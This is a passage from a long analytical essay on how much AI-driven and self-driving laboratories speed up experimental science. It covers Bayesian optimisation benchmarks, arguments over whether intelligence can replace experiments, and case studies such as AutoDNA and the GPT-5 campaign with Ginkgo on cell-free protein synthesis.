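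Fifty chemists and engineers from the company and four universities could each choose five experiments per round for up to 20 rounds, using only their own knowledge and the results so far. The algorithm ran 50 times under the same limits, starting each time with five random experiments. The team described each chemical by properties computed mostly with DFT, so that the algorithm could treat similar molecules as neighbours.

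In the opening round, people's best yields were about 15% higher than the algorithm's, as one would expect, since the algorithm's first choices were random. By the fifteenth experiment the algorithm's average was ahead, but the difference only became statistically significant after 25 experiments. Every run of the algorithm found conditions with the highest possible yield, usually within 50 experiments. Of the 50 people, 28 came within 1% of that yield.

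The three best combinations all used the same unusual ligand. Shields and colleagues suggest that chemists may be biased towards ligands they know from related reactions, while the algorithm had no such bias. The team also started the algorithm with the players' first choices instead of random ones, which improved the first round but made little difference later. Prior knowledge of chemistry, whether from a person or a language model, may therefore matter less in a long campaign than in one of only ten experiments.

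Part of the algorithm's lead came from persistence. Many people stopped early, often because they thought they had found the best conditions. If we assume that everyone who stopped early would have reached a 100% yield in their next round, the difference between people and the algorithm is no longer significant, though the team rightly calls this assumption unrealistic. The algorithm also had some help, since the team had tuned its settings on six other palladium-catalysed reactions.

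The journal's referees disagreed about the comparison. In the published *Peer Review File*, one praised the game as a creative way to test the software and educate chemists. The other objected that nobody needs an algorithm to search a space small enough to measure completely, and that without repeat measurements there was no evidence that a yield of 99% differs from one of 100%. The second point also weakens the claim, in the review by Adesiji and colleagues, that none of the experts found the global optimum, and for a working chemist a yield within 1% of the best is just as good.

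The objection about size matters more for the question of speed. Shields and colleagues estimated that a reasonable search would cover about a million combinations. They used chemical knowledge and earlier experiments to reduce these to 10,080, then cut them to 1,728 by grouping similar ligands and picking 12. People had therefore excluded more than 99% of the possibilities before the algorithm started. Princeton University's *Chemistry and computer science join forces to apply artificial intelligence* (2021) describes this as the normal way to use the software, with the user first listing the plausible experiments. In it, Shields says human expertise will always be valuable in some cases.

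The game produced no acceleration factor for the review's table. One of the two factors that involve people comes from Nakayama and colleagues, who simulated the search for the best synthesis temperature. People needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed ten, which gives a factor of 1.3. Even this gain required well-chosen settings for the algorithm. But with only one variable, a person can plot the results and see the peak, so the algorithm's advantage may well be larger in harder problems.

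The other factor, also 1.3, comes from a study of battery electrolytes by Dave and colleagues. The table lists it as random search compared with people, which suggests that random search needed slightly fewer experiments than human experts did. If so, experts do not always choose experiments better than chance. These cases are too few and too different to give a typical factor for algorithms against experts. Anyone who uses the median of 6 to forecast the speed-up over present-day laboratories is assuming that the scientists there do no better than the mostly simple reference methods in the table.

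### Noise, missing failures and the cost of an experiment

Real measurements vary even when the conditions stay the same, which slows the algorithm. In the example above, suppose that repeated runs at 80 °C differed with a standard deviation of 10 points. The Gaussian process would then raise its prediction at 80 °C from 40% to only 56%, rather than to the measured 60%, and it would need further runs to become as certain as it would be without noise. Adesiji and colleagues simulated noisy experiments with two variables and found that noise delayed the point at which the algorithm's advantage was greatest. The delay was drastic when the result changed sharply with the conditions, because a narrow peak is easy to mistake for noise.

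Standard versions of the method also assume that errors are independent and equally large everywhere. A laboratory robot can break both assumptions. If a dirty nozzle lowers every yield for a whole afternoon, the algorithm may learn to avoid good conditions.

The published factors are probably too high on average, although nobody has measured by how much. A team whose algorithm does no better than random search has little reason to write a paper about it, and 60% of the studies of self-driving laboratories in the review reported no benchmark. Some of the teams that reported none may have lacked the money for a second campaign. According to the review, benchmarks help to justify building these laboratories, so their builders have a reason to prefer favourable comparisons. The review's senior author, Keith Brown, co-authored the studies behind three of the seven factors labelled experimental.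 Chance also affects the factors, since two campaigns in the same laboratory can produce different ones.

According to Adesiji and colleagues, published factors also tend to leave out the experiments that teams did to set the limits of the search or to get the laboratory working. They suggest that long campaigns can spread this preparation over more experiments. But this conflicts with their finding that the algorithm's advantage peaks early, unless the laboratory can reuse the setup for many different problems.

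An acceleration factor also treats every experiment as equally expensive and gives no credit for a useful failure. If a reaction fails in a way that rules out a whole class of solvents, the chemist has learned something, but the best yield so far has not changed. *Return on Experiment* (2026), a preprint, proposes to measure

RoE = Δ*I* / *C*

where Δ*I* is the information gained and *C* is the cost in time, materials, money and computing. One way to measure Δ*I* is by how much an experiment reduces the model's average uncertainty about all the possible conditions. A cheap failure can then score higher than an expensive success.

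This measure is closer to what a laboratory manager wants to know, but it is reliable only if the model estimates its uncertainty accurately. With an overconfident model, it would show a large gain in information after every experiment. The preprint therefore requires teams to report calibration, meaning how often the true results fall within the model's predicted range. The measure can also reward an algorithm for learning about conditions that no chemist would use, so the preprint presents it as a supplement to the existing measures.

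## Whether greater intelligence reduces the need for experiments

An algorithm that knows no chemistry can already reduce the number of experiments needed by choosing them well. Some defenders of rapid acceleration expect a system far more intelligent than people to reduce it much further, because it could often work out the answer from existing observations.

### The argument from information efficiency

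Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that greater intelligence reduces the need for experiments in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit of information per second. Over a month and a half, people receive a picture of about four million bits, and another picture follows every ten years. They spend the decades in between on theory, and by the fifth picture they know almost exactly what to expect.

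Yudkowsky argues that scientists, Einstein included, use very little of the information in their data. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher.

A yes-or-no result can on average rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so finding the right one among *M* equally likely hypotheses takes at least about log₂ *M* results, or about ten for a thousand hypotheses. A researcher who tests them one at a time may need hundreds, so choosing better experiments could greatly reduce the number needed. But reaching the minimum of ten requires error-free results and, at every step, a feasible experiment that splits the remaining hypotheses in half.

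Ross King's early Robot Scientist used a modest version of this strategy to work out what yeast genes do. According to *Using a logical model to predict the growth of yeast*, the system looked for the experiment most likely to refute the largest number of hypotheses. *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions* reports that this worked significantly better than choosing experiments at random, though random choice is again a weak baseline.

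*Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down*, an answer on AISafety.info, says that noticing a hypothesis often takes nearly as much information as confirming it. It also suggests that a superintelligence could survey many routes to a technology and pick the one that needs the fewest experiments, even if people would have chosen a different one.

A newer statement of the argument, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, comes from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It accepts that experiments limit the pace of technology but lists several ways to substitute thinking for testing. For example, a fast thinker could run many tests at once and untangle the messy data afterwards, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

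People already replace some experiments with thought when experiments are slow or expensive. Programmers try things constantly because a failed test sets them back little, whereas the engineers of a space probe think for years and pack as many experiments into it as they can. These examples don't show how far thought can replace experiments, because space engineers also rely on physics that earlier experiments established.

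### What existing data cannot decide

Some questions have no answer in the data, however clever the reader. Bayes' rule shows why. For two hypotheses A and B,

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The left side is the odds between the hypotheses after seeing the data, and the last fraction is the odds before seeing them. If both hypotheses predict the data equally well, the middle fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. Philosophers call this underdetermination. A reader can still prefer the simpler hypothesis, but that preference does not come from the data.

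A webcam film of an apple falling 1.2 metres in half a second in a closed room cannot show whether the room is standing on Earth or inside a spaceship accelerating at 9.8 metres per second squared. Both hypotheses predict the same film, so a thousand more films of falling apples would not help. A sensitive gravity meter could distinguish them, but someone would have to build it and take the readings. If it were carried up 100 metres, its reading would drop by about 0.003% on Earth and stay practically the same in the ship.

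The spaceship comes from a reply to Yudkowsky by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. titotal points out that after the first few frames of a falling apple, further frames add almost no information. The films also can't show that masses attract each other. By titotal's estimate, two apples half a metre apart pull on each other with about two trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple ten billion times as hard. Henry Cavendish needed a purpose-built apparatus, shielded from draughts, to measure such a force.

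Yudkowsky and titotal are partly addressing different questions. Yudkowsky claims only that the superintelligence would think of general relativity, and he accepts that data cannot inform anyone about something uncorrelated with the data. titotal shows that the superintelligence could not establish the theory from those frames. Whether it could establish the theory matters more for the speed of science, because scientists must still wait for an experiment when they cannot yet confirm a hypothesis. titotal also grants that a real AI would have far more data than a few frames.

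General relativity is a better example for the defenders than the apple. Astronomers first tested the theory on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919, but the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement argues that the wait held up no real progress. The theory already explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. But Einstein could do without a new measurement because astronomers had already found this drift, which is only about a hundredth of a degree per century, through long and very precise observation.

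How far greater intelligence could reduce the need for experiments therefore depends on how many relevant but unexplained measurements a field already has. Particle physics, one of Amodei's examples, has too few. Cell biology has a lot of data, but little of it comes from altering two genes at once.

### How well current models use knowledge and results

Current language models have read far more chemistry than any chemist, though they are not superintelligent. If knowledge and reasoning could replace many experiments, these models should need fewer trials than an algorithm that starts with no knowledge of chemistry.

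Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, tested this with five leading models on seven datasets covering proteins, chemical reactions, catalysts and other materials. In each round, a model proposed a batch of experiments and received the stored results. The models sometimes saw the full chemical description and sometimes only unlabelled options. The description was worth about one batch of experiments (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 2.6), so the true benefit may be zero.

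On average, no version of the language models decisively beat the ordinary statistical methods, though they beat the best of those methods on two datasets. The models adjusted too much to new results and kept proposing candidates close to those already tested, even though 92% of their written reasoning mentioned exploring. Two models also consistently avoided the best ligand in a reaction dataset, a mistake similar to the bias towards familiar ligands that Shields and colleagues suspected in chemists.

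An earlier study, *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) by Gupta, Hartford and Liu, found that its models had the opposite fault of ignoring feedback. According to Akke and colleagues, they did no worse when the true results were randomly shuffled. The models and tasks differed, but in both studies the language models used experimental results poorly.

One result from a physical laboratory suggests that greater intelligence can reduce the need for experiments. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), a robot mixed dyes to match a target spectrum, and a language model reached the target in fewer rounds than Bayesian optimisation. However, this is an easy task for a model with prior knowledge, because dye colours combine according to well-known rules.

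### Three systems from 2026

*Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) proposes a single AI agent that would save laboratory time in two ways. One is by reducing the number of rounds of experiments. A language model would use the literature, expert knowledge and past results to suggest experiments, and discard those the laboratory can't perform. In the paper's example of growing cells that produce antibodies, the agent would adjust the feeding, acidity, temperature and oxygen from round to round.

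Second, the agent would use a quick measurement to predict the result of a slow one, and run the slow one only when the prediction is uncertain. In metal printing, for example, a quick hardness test can replace a test of tensile strength within one family of alloys. The prediction fails if the metal contains hidden pores, which weaken a part under tension without affecting its hardness. This would shorten each round, but the agent would still need to make the sample.

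Hur and Lee plan to compare the first part with human-guided design, random search, grid search and plain Bayesian optimisation. They have published no results, so their work is evidence only that researchers take the idea seriously. The second part has some independent support. Torresi and Friederich (2025), in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, found that using intermediate measurements substantially shortened the search for good solutions in a wide range of scenarios.

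A group led from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden went further and ran the experiments (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*). The group started with a database of about 60,000 facts about baker's yeast. A program searched the facts for patterns and linked those patterns to measured levels of amino acids, which produced 1,933 hypotheses. A typical one is that yeast with more arginine in its cells will be less resistant to caffeine. Language models designed the tests, and automated equipment grew the yeast and analysed its chemistry. People still prepared stock solutions, moved some plates and files, and reviewed the safety of each experiment.

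The group evaluated nine hypotheses, less than half a percent of the number on the list. Each predicted that adding a nutrient would raise its level inside the cells and that this would change the yeast's resistance to some stress. Resistance clearly changed in six cases. Three of these changes were in the predicted direction, and in only one of those three did the nutrient's level inside the cells also rise as predicted. Three out of six is no better than chance, though six cases are too few to judge the method. The experiments had control nutrients, but the group did not compare the system's choices with those of biologists or with random ones, so it is unknown whether the reasoning saved any experiments.

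In two of the nine cases, the group did make fuller use of existing data. It checked one hypothesis without a new experiment, because an earlier experiment had already used the same nutrient and stress as a control. It formed another by reanalysing the chemistry of an earlier experiment. This hypothesis was that a compound called aminoadipate would protect yeast against formic acid, and a new test showed a partial effect.

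The long list is also an example of Anandkumar's haystack, because software produced hypotheses much faster than the laboratory could test them. Some of the same researchers had described a remedy in *Genesis* (Tiukova, Brunnsåker and colleagues, 2024), which presents a planned robot scientist that would run a thousand cycles of hypothesis and experiment a day. At that rate it could test the whole list in two days, but this would speed up the experiments without reducing the number needed.

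The third system designs materials. In November 2026, Pires, Cavignac and colleagues, in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, connected the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 to a large database of computed crystals, several predictive models and a table of 17.4 billion possible reactions between stable compounds. They asked for a cheap, non-toxic solar material that nobody had tried in a cell, and gave the same model three different sets of tools:

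| Tools | Proposal | Plan for making it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Sr₂ZnP₂, made once before but apparently never tested for solar cells | Ingredients, container, temperatures and likely impurities |
| Everything except the reaction table and the group's written know-how | KCuZrS₃, first made in 1992 | Mostly borrowed from the literature, with no computed checks |
| Web search only | Ba₃Zr₂S₇, already discussed in the literature | Adapted from papers on related compounds |

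Each row is a single run, so chance may explain some of the differences. Still, the model was the same throughout, and access to stored calculations and know-how changed the quality of its plan. The full version also saved planning time, taking under four and a half minutes for work that Pires and colleagues say can take a researcher days. They made none of the compounds, so the number of failed syntheses avoided is unknown.

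Another question in the same study is an example of underdetermination, where good reasoning could identify the right experiment but not replace it. The agent found a possible new compound, Ba₄ZrS₆. According to the calculations, the known compound Ba₂ZrS₄ would be unstable if Ba₄ZrS₆ existed. The reaction that decides between them releases only 18 meV per atom, while the typical error for such compounds is 83 meV per atom. The agent concluded that the calculation could not settle the question and proposed running the reaction.

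### New instruments and accidents

Another objection is that an automated laboratory can only run experiments that its instruments allow. Its software picks the highest-scoring experiment from a fixed set, and *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that instruments, robots, safety rules and protocols limit this set. A cleverer algorithm scores the options better but does not add new ones. King also observes that a self-driving laboratory can optimise a target efficiently without forming or testing a scientific hypothesis.

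An automated laboratory might miss a discovery like penicillin, which Alexander Fleming made after noticing that a stray mould was killing the bacteria in one of his dishes. For example, the laboratory might alter the DNA of bacteria to make them produce more of some chemical. If one altered gene happened to make a powerful new antibiotic, the antibiotic would kill the culture. The laboratory would record a yield of zero, and the algorithm would learn to avoid such genes.

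This failure is fairly simple to fix if the laboratory also measures whether the cells are alive. Software can predict every measurement, not just the yield, and flag results that differ from its predictions. The Chalmers system recorded one such result when lysine protected yeast against high sugar concentrations, although the hypothesis had predicted harm. But this works only for quantities that the laboratory measures. If the accidental product had an unusual optical property and the laboratory had no suitable camera, the property would not appear in the data.

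New tools have also driven much of the history of science. The physicist Freeman Dyson counted about twenty scientific revolutions due to new tools in the past five hundred years, and seven due to new concepts. The importance of tools makes Amodei hopeful because he expects AI to supply the skill needed to invent them.

The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement likewise suggests that an AI could design faster experimental devices, such as a bacterium that makes a set of drugs at once or responds to radio signals. It cites the Human Genome Project as a precedent. The project finished two years early, and researchers mapped most of the genome in its last two years using improved methods and equipment. The project shows how much new tools can speed up research, but people developed those tools, and the work still took 13 years.

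The evidence that AI can do the same is much weaker. None of the three systems from 2026 designed a new instrument. The closest case so far is Anandkumar's catheter. Many instruments, such as microscopes, rely on physics with known equations, so simulation may work better for designing them than for studying most of biology. An instrument that depends on living parts, like the radio-controlled bacterium, would first need many experiments of its own.

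## How many experiments autonomous laboratories perform

When only an experiment can settle a question, a laboratory can still try to run it faster. One machine can fill hundreds of small wells in the time a person needs for a few. Published campaigns range from 143 experiments to more than 50,000. A smaller campaign is not necessarily less impressive, because an experiment can mean anything from mixing a few drops of liquid to growing human cells for weeks.

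### From an instruction to a result

AutoDNA, an automated laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, turns typed requests into physical experiments. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how its language-model agents divide the work. One agent plans a procedure, another checks that the reagents are in stock, and a third writes the code that drives the machines. The software makes this possible by reducing each instrument to a few simple commands. A thermal cycler, which holds tubes at a chosen temperature, has one command to set the temperature and one to start. Another agent runs the code and returns the measurements to the planner, which decides whether to change the procedure and try again.

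In a test that looked for particular DNA sequences, robotic arms and pipettes mixed the reagents, a thermal cycler heated the tubes, and a fluorometer measured how brightly they glowed. The code-writing agent inferred on its own that the tubes needed lids during heating. It also initially omitted a reagent transfer, but corrected the error before the instruments could heat and measure empty wells.

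OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used AI for a narrower task. In Smith, Wong and colleagues' *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, GPT-5 chose which ingredients to mix and in what amounts. A program rejected any design the equipment could not carry out, and Ginkgo's staff had written the machine protocols in advance. In the laboratory, each cart holds one instrument and a robotic arm, and a track carries samples between carts.

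How a laboratory moves its materials largely determines how many experiments it can run. Robotic arms are the most flexible option because they can use equipment made for people, but they handle only a few objects at a time. In 2020, a group at the University of Liverpool put an arm on a wheeled base so it could move between instruments in a chemistry laboratory. It ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 86 a day, in search of better catalysts for making hydrogen from water. Arms can also handle powders, as they did in the 17-day campaign of Berkeley's A-Lab. King, Peter and Courtney write in an essay for the OECD that robotic hands are still clumsy with the range of tubes in a typical laboratory, and that an arm lifting a 50-gram tube is often an industrial model designed to lift 5 kilograms of metal.

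Plates are faster for liquids. A standard plastic plate has a grid of small wells, often 96 or 384, and machines from different makers can fill, shake or read it. King and colleagues credit the standard format with raising productivity a hundredfold to a thousandfold, and compare it to the shipping container. Plates are less useful for reactions that need a lot of material, and a reaction in a tiny well can behave differently from one in a larger vessel.

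In a flow reactor, pumps push liquids through a thin tube, where they react on the way to a detector, so nothing has to carry samples. The usual method loses much of the time this saves because the system waits for the flow to settle before measuring. In AIChE's *Speeding Up "Self-Driving" Labs* (2025), the chemical engineer Milad Abolhasani explains that a ten-minute reaction can require waiting 20 to 30 minutes for one measurement. His group at North Carolina State University instead runs the experiments continuously and measures while the conditions change.

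This produces ten times as much data, but the gain in exploring new chemistry is at least threefold, according to the article. One likely reason is that neighbouring measurements come from nearly identical conditions, so each extra one gives the algorithm little new information.

### What counts as one experiment

King and colleagues report that Adam, an early robot scientist that studied yeast, began more than 100 experiments a day. It also made more than 10,000 measurements a day, because it checked the growth of every culture every 20 minutes. Both figures are correct, but citing only the second could make Adam seem faster.

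AutoDNA's most complex task is even harder to count. Wu and colleagues had it write a 46-byte quotation into 78 short strands of DNA, store them, and read the text back. This took 162.9 hours and 9,365 steps on 25 instruments, with each command, such as setting a temperature, counted as a step. In the version that *Nature* published in November 2026, the task took about 200 hours, and 中村 (2026) reports 11,382 operations in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*. The task could be counted as one experiment, as 78 (one per strand), or as more than 11,000 (one per operation).

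The total for the Ginkgo campaign also depends on what is counted. The laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures, usually in four copies each, which gave almost 150,000 data points. The 480 plates that GPT-5 designed held 29,527 of these mixtures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives 36,000 as the number of different mixtures and also as the number of reactions, although there were about four times as many reactions as mixtures.

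Experiments in different fields also differ in difficulty. Ginkgo's machines mixed drops of liquid, left them for about a day and measured how much they glowed. By contrast, Tobias and Wahab describe a robot that tested 143 conditions for turning stem cells into retinal cells and had to keep the cultures alive and free of contamination throughout. Ranking these two laboratories by number of experiments would mostly show whose experiments are quicker and easier. A comparison is more informative when a robot and a person do the same task.

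### Comparisons with manual work

Such comparisons are rare, and the best-known figures often compare a robot with something else.

| Campaign | Output | Duration | What people did | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool mobile robot (2020) | 688 experiments | 8 days | Set up the laboratory; the robot then ran by itself | – |
| GPT-5 with Ginkgo (Smith and colleagues) | 36,000 mixtures | 6 months | Wrote protocols, made and loaded reagents, improved ingredients, ran the final tests in tubes | A real campaign at Northwestern University: 1,231 mixtures in 4 months |
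| AutoDNA data storage (Wu and colleagues) | One sentence written and read back, in 9,365 steps | 162.9 hours | Restocked reagents | No manual time given |
| Solar cells at Hong Kong Polytechnic University | 50,764 cells | Undisclosed | – | 24 years for one researcher, by a website's own estimate |

The 24-year estimate for the solar cells comes from Live in the Future's *A Robot Ran 50,764 Solar Cell Experiments*, which assumes that a skilled researcher makes and tests eight cells a day. The article says that working in batches might raise this to 15 or 20, which would cut the estimate to between 10 and 13 years. The speed-up is unknown because the university has not disclosed how long its robots took. The website puts it at about fiftyfold if they took six months and twelvefold if they took two years.

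Freedom Bunker, a news website, reports that AutoDNA ran concurrent protocols 3.2 times faster in the *Nature* version of the paper. The 2025 preprint gives a similar figure of 3.6 for work on improving a method for making DNA. The system merged several similar procedures so that one movement of a multi-channel pipette could fill several tubes, which cut the time from 1,434.7 minutes to 398.7. But the comparison was with the same machine running the procedures one after another, and a technician with a multi-channel pipette would be unlikely to work that way either. When three users asked for three different experiments, sharing the instruments cut the total time from 472.7 minutes to 303.9, a factor of only 1.6.

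Wu and colleagues do compare AutoDNA with people on quality. Its method for making DNA reached an average yield of 97.7% for each added letter, about the same as the best result people had published. Abolhasani, who also commented on AutoDNA, praised its autonomy and how easily it incorporates different equipment. These seem to be its real advances, and they could save a biologist many hours of programming even if the experiments ran no faster.

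King and colleagues calculate that a laboratory working eight hours a day, five days a week, is in use about 25% of the time. A robot working around the clock at a person's pace would therefore do about four times as much. Any further gain has to come from handling samples faster or handling more of them at once. The gain from longer hours is less than fourfold for experiments such as cell cultures, which already continue overnight when no one is in the laboratory.

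### GPT-5 and the cost of making protein

The Ginkgo campaign is the most useful of these cases because researchers had recently worked on the same problem without GPT-5. In cell-free protein synthesis, biologists break cells open and use their contents, called lysate, to make a protein outside living cells. They add DNA that encodes the protein, along with salts, amino acids and a source of energy. The ingredients interact, so the best mixture is hard to find by intuition. GPT-5's task was to lower the cost per gram of making a green fluorescent protein this way. The protein suits automation because a machine can measure its quantity by its glow.

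The baseline came from Olsen, Copeland and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*. Their campaign at Northwestern University tested 1,231 mixtures in four months, following a statistical plan meant to remove unnecessary ingredients and expensive sources of energy. Smith and colleagues calculate the cost of the best Northwestern mixture from its published figures, as the cost of a litre of reaction divided by the grams of protein it yields:

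$1,676 per litre / 2.4 grams per litre = $698 per gram

The best mixture in the Ginkgo campaign yielded 3.04 grams per litre at $422 per gram, which implies a cost of about $1,283 per litre. The 40% saving per gram therefore comes from a 23% lower cost per litre and a 27% higher yield.

The six rounds differed in more than the mixtures that GPT-5 chose:

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | New in this round | Result |
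|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started with no data or examples | Starting point |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results of the first round | Lower cost per litre, similar yield |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Some ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for | Lower cost per litre, higher yield |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, software for data analysis, fuller measurements, the Northwestern preprint, better lysate, a new DNA design | A jump in both |
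| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Little | Lower cost per litre, higher yield |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Scoring of GPT-5's reasoning against criteria written by experts | Similar cost per litre, much higher yield |

The jump in the fourth round came after at least six simultaneous changes. Ginkgo's staff were responsible for two of them, the lysate and the DNA, and the preprint gave GPT-5 the results of the campaign it was trying to beat. Smith and colleagues credit the changes together, and their data cannot separate their effects. Before GPT-5 saw the preprint, it had already proposed several of the ingredients that made the Northwestern recipe cheap, including ribose and potassium phosphate, so it did not simply copy that recipe.

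Part of the saving came from decisions that GPT-5 did not make. Lysate and DNA account for more than 90% of the cost of the Northwestern mixture. Ginkgo's standard protocol used less of both, with lysate at 25% of the volume instead of 30% and DNA at 5 nanomolar instead of 8.7. The cost of the remaining ingredients fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein. If those figures refer to the same two mixtures, only about $65 of the $393 saved per litre came from the remaining ingredients, and the rest came from using less lysate and DNA.

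If the Northwestern mixture had kept its full yield with these smaller amounts, it would have cost about $560 per gram, and roughly half of the improvement would have needed no new recipe. But it would probably have made less protein, because the lysate contains the machinery that makes the protein. GPT-5 therefore deserves some credit for mixtures that made more protein with less lysate. Testing both recipes side by side, with the same lysate and DNA, would show how much credit it deserves.

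The headline figures also come from tubes that people filled by hand. The robots screened the mixtures in 384-well plates, where less oxygen reaches the liquid. The winning mixture yielded only 0.29 grams per litre in the plates, about a tenth of its yield in tubes. Of the six finalists, it had the lowest yield in plates and the lowest cost in tubes. The differences between the finalists are small compared with the measurement errors, but they suggest that the fast plate test only roughly predicted the results of the slower tube test.

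Another finalist yielded 0.72 grams per litre in plates, against an estimated 0.25 for the Northwestern mixture, and cost only slightly more in tubes, at $430 per gram. It may be more useful to other automated laboratories, which also work in plates, although its measured yield varied by about half between replicates.

### What the larger number of experiments bought

The Ginkgo campaign tested 29 times as many mixtures as the Northwestern one, or about 20 times as many per month, and cut the cost by 40%. That saving seems small for so many more tests, partly because later savings are usually harder to find than early ones. Michael Jewett, whose group set the baseline, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

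It is unclear how many of the 36,000 mixtures the campaign needed. Smith and colleagues report no parallel campaign using Bayesian optimisation or random choice with the same budget, so no acceleration factor is available. They tried ranking GPT-5's designs with a second language model acting as a senior scientist. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with low scores, and costs kept falling in two rounds without scoring.

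The large number of experiments did help with noise. In the first round, copies of the same mixture sometimes differed by more than 40%. The staff diluted some ingredients so the machines could dispense them more accurately, and changed others to stop solids from forming. These changes reduced the typical variation to 17%. With thousands of mixtures, the team could also compare whole groups. In the last round, mixtures with the cheap ingredient spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it. But GPT-5 did not add spermidine at random, so other ingredients may explain part of the difference. Smith and colleagues call this and similar patterns plausible but say they need further tests.

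The campaign produced less general knowledge than its size might suggest. When the team tried to make twelve other proteins with one of the best mixtures, a sensitive test detected nine, and only six had yields high enough to see with a standard laboratory method. OpenAI acknowledges that the results still need to be shown for other proteins and cell-free systems.

Running fewer tests is sometimes a better use of money. Eve, a robot scientist for drug discovery, can test every compound in a collection or learn from the first results and test only the promising ones. King and colleagues write that the selective method is cheaper in most circumstances because it saves time and compounds. King led the work on Eve, so this is not an independent assessment, but it makes sense where each compound is expensive. Ginkgo's drops of liquid cost little by comparison, so Ginkgo could afford to be less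 selective.

### Capacity, stoppages and set-up time

A laboratory's stated capacity is often a short-term rate multiplied by the hours in a day. *Polymer Brushes and Grafted Polymers* (2026) describes a workflow for spray-coating thin films that runs about four experiments an hour and "up to 100" a day. Four an hour for 24 hours is 96, so the daily figure leaves no time for refilling, cleaning or repairs. PoLARIS, another automated system from 2026, ran 120 experiments in 12 hours. At that rate it would run 240 a day, but the run does not show whether the machine could keep up that pace overnight or for a month.

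Counting equipment is an even less reliable way to estimate how many experiments a laboratory performs. King and colleagues describe the planned robot scientist Genesis as a thousandfold increase on an ordinary laboratory because it would have 10,000 miniature fermenters, compared with about ten in a manual laboratory. Its throughput would be a thousand times higher only if nearly all the fermenters ran at once and gave usable results, and if the rest of the laboratory could prepare and analyse that many samples.

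The Ginkgo campaign's average pace was far below what its machines could do in a good week. It ran about 580 plates in six months, or roughly three a day. A reaction normally took 20 hours, but a round took about a month on average. Smith and colleagues don't break down the remaining time. Some of it must have gone into running dozens of plates per round, and some into work the robots could not do, such as buying new ingredients, improving the lysate and finding out why copies of the same mixture gave different results. Other work in the laboratory also stretched some incubations to 30 hours.

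People did much of this work. Live in the Future describes the campaign as having "zero human intervention", but the paper's list of contributions names eight people who prepared and loaded materials or ran manual experiments, eight who made lysate and six who monitored the laboratory remotely. Smith and colleagues say that reagents and consumables, not staff, dominate the costs of an autonomous laboratory. Even so, running twenty such campaigns at once would require people for each one, at least with the methods of 2026.

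By contrast, GPT-5 caused few failures. Only two of its 480 plates had serious design errors. One design called for more ingredients than a well could hold under the protocol, and in the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose. The software had rejected other faulty designs before they reached the laboratory. To allow for these rejections, the team generated twice as many designs as it needed.

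Leaving out set-up time can make a laboratory appear several times faster. OpenAI writes that GPT-5 needed three rounds and two months to beat the previous record. That count starts when GPT-5 received its new tools and the Northwestern preprint, so it leaves out the first four months and half of the plates. *Scientific American* combined the two months with all 36,000 mixtures, which gives 18,000 mixtures a month. The average over the full six months was 6,000 a month.

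Those first four months belong in the count, because the later rounds used the data, the ingredients and the more accurate dispensing that came out of them. A fair figure for throughput would be

*N* / (*T*set-up + *T*running + *T*stopped)

where *N* is the number of completed experiments and each *T* is a length of time. Suppose a robot takes 180 days to set up and then runs 100 experiments a day, while a technician starts immediately and runs 10 a day. The technician is ahead for the first 200 days, until both have completed 2,000 experiments. The robot is therefore the slower choice for a campaign of 688 experiments, and much the faster one for a campaign of 36,000.

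The robot is also worth using if the laboratory can reuse the same set-up for many smaller campaigns, which depends on how easily the equipment adapts to new tasks. Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* states that many automated systems sit unused because their builders designed them for only one or two procedures. Ginkgo sells a more flexible alternative, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but its own campaign supports the point. Its carts already existed and could do other work, but the team still needed months to get one type of reaction running well.

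## How reliable autonomous laboratories are

A laboratory can complete thousands of experiments and still produce few usable results. Three kinds of failure lower the usable fraction, *y*, in the campaign formula. In a handling failure, the machines depart from the protocol, for example because a robotic arm drops a tube. In a measurement failure, the machines follow the protocol but the reading is too noisy or ambiguous to answer the question. In an interpretation failure, the reading is good enough but the software draws the wrong conclusion from it.

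An experiment has to escape all three, so the shares multiply:

*y* = *h* × *m* × *i*

where *h* is the share of attempts that the machines carry out correctly, *m* is the share of those that give a sound measurement, and *i* is the share of those that the software reads correctly. If the shares are 96%, 90% and 90%, *y* is only 78%.

A wrong conclusion is harder to notice than a dropped tube, which usually leaves a gap in the data. Because the wrong conclusion looks like a result, the laboratory counts it as a success and uses it to choose later experiments. But the measurement is still on record, so a person can reinterpret it later.

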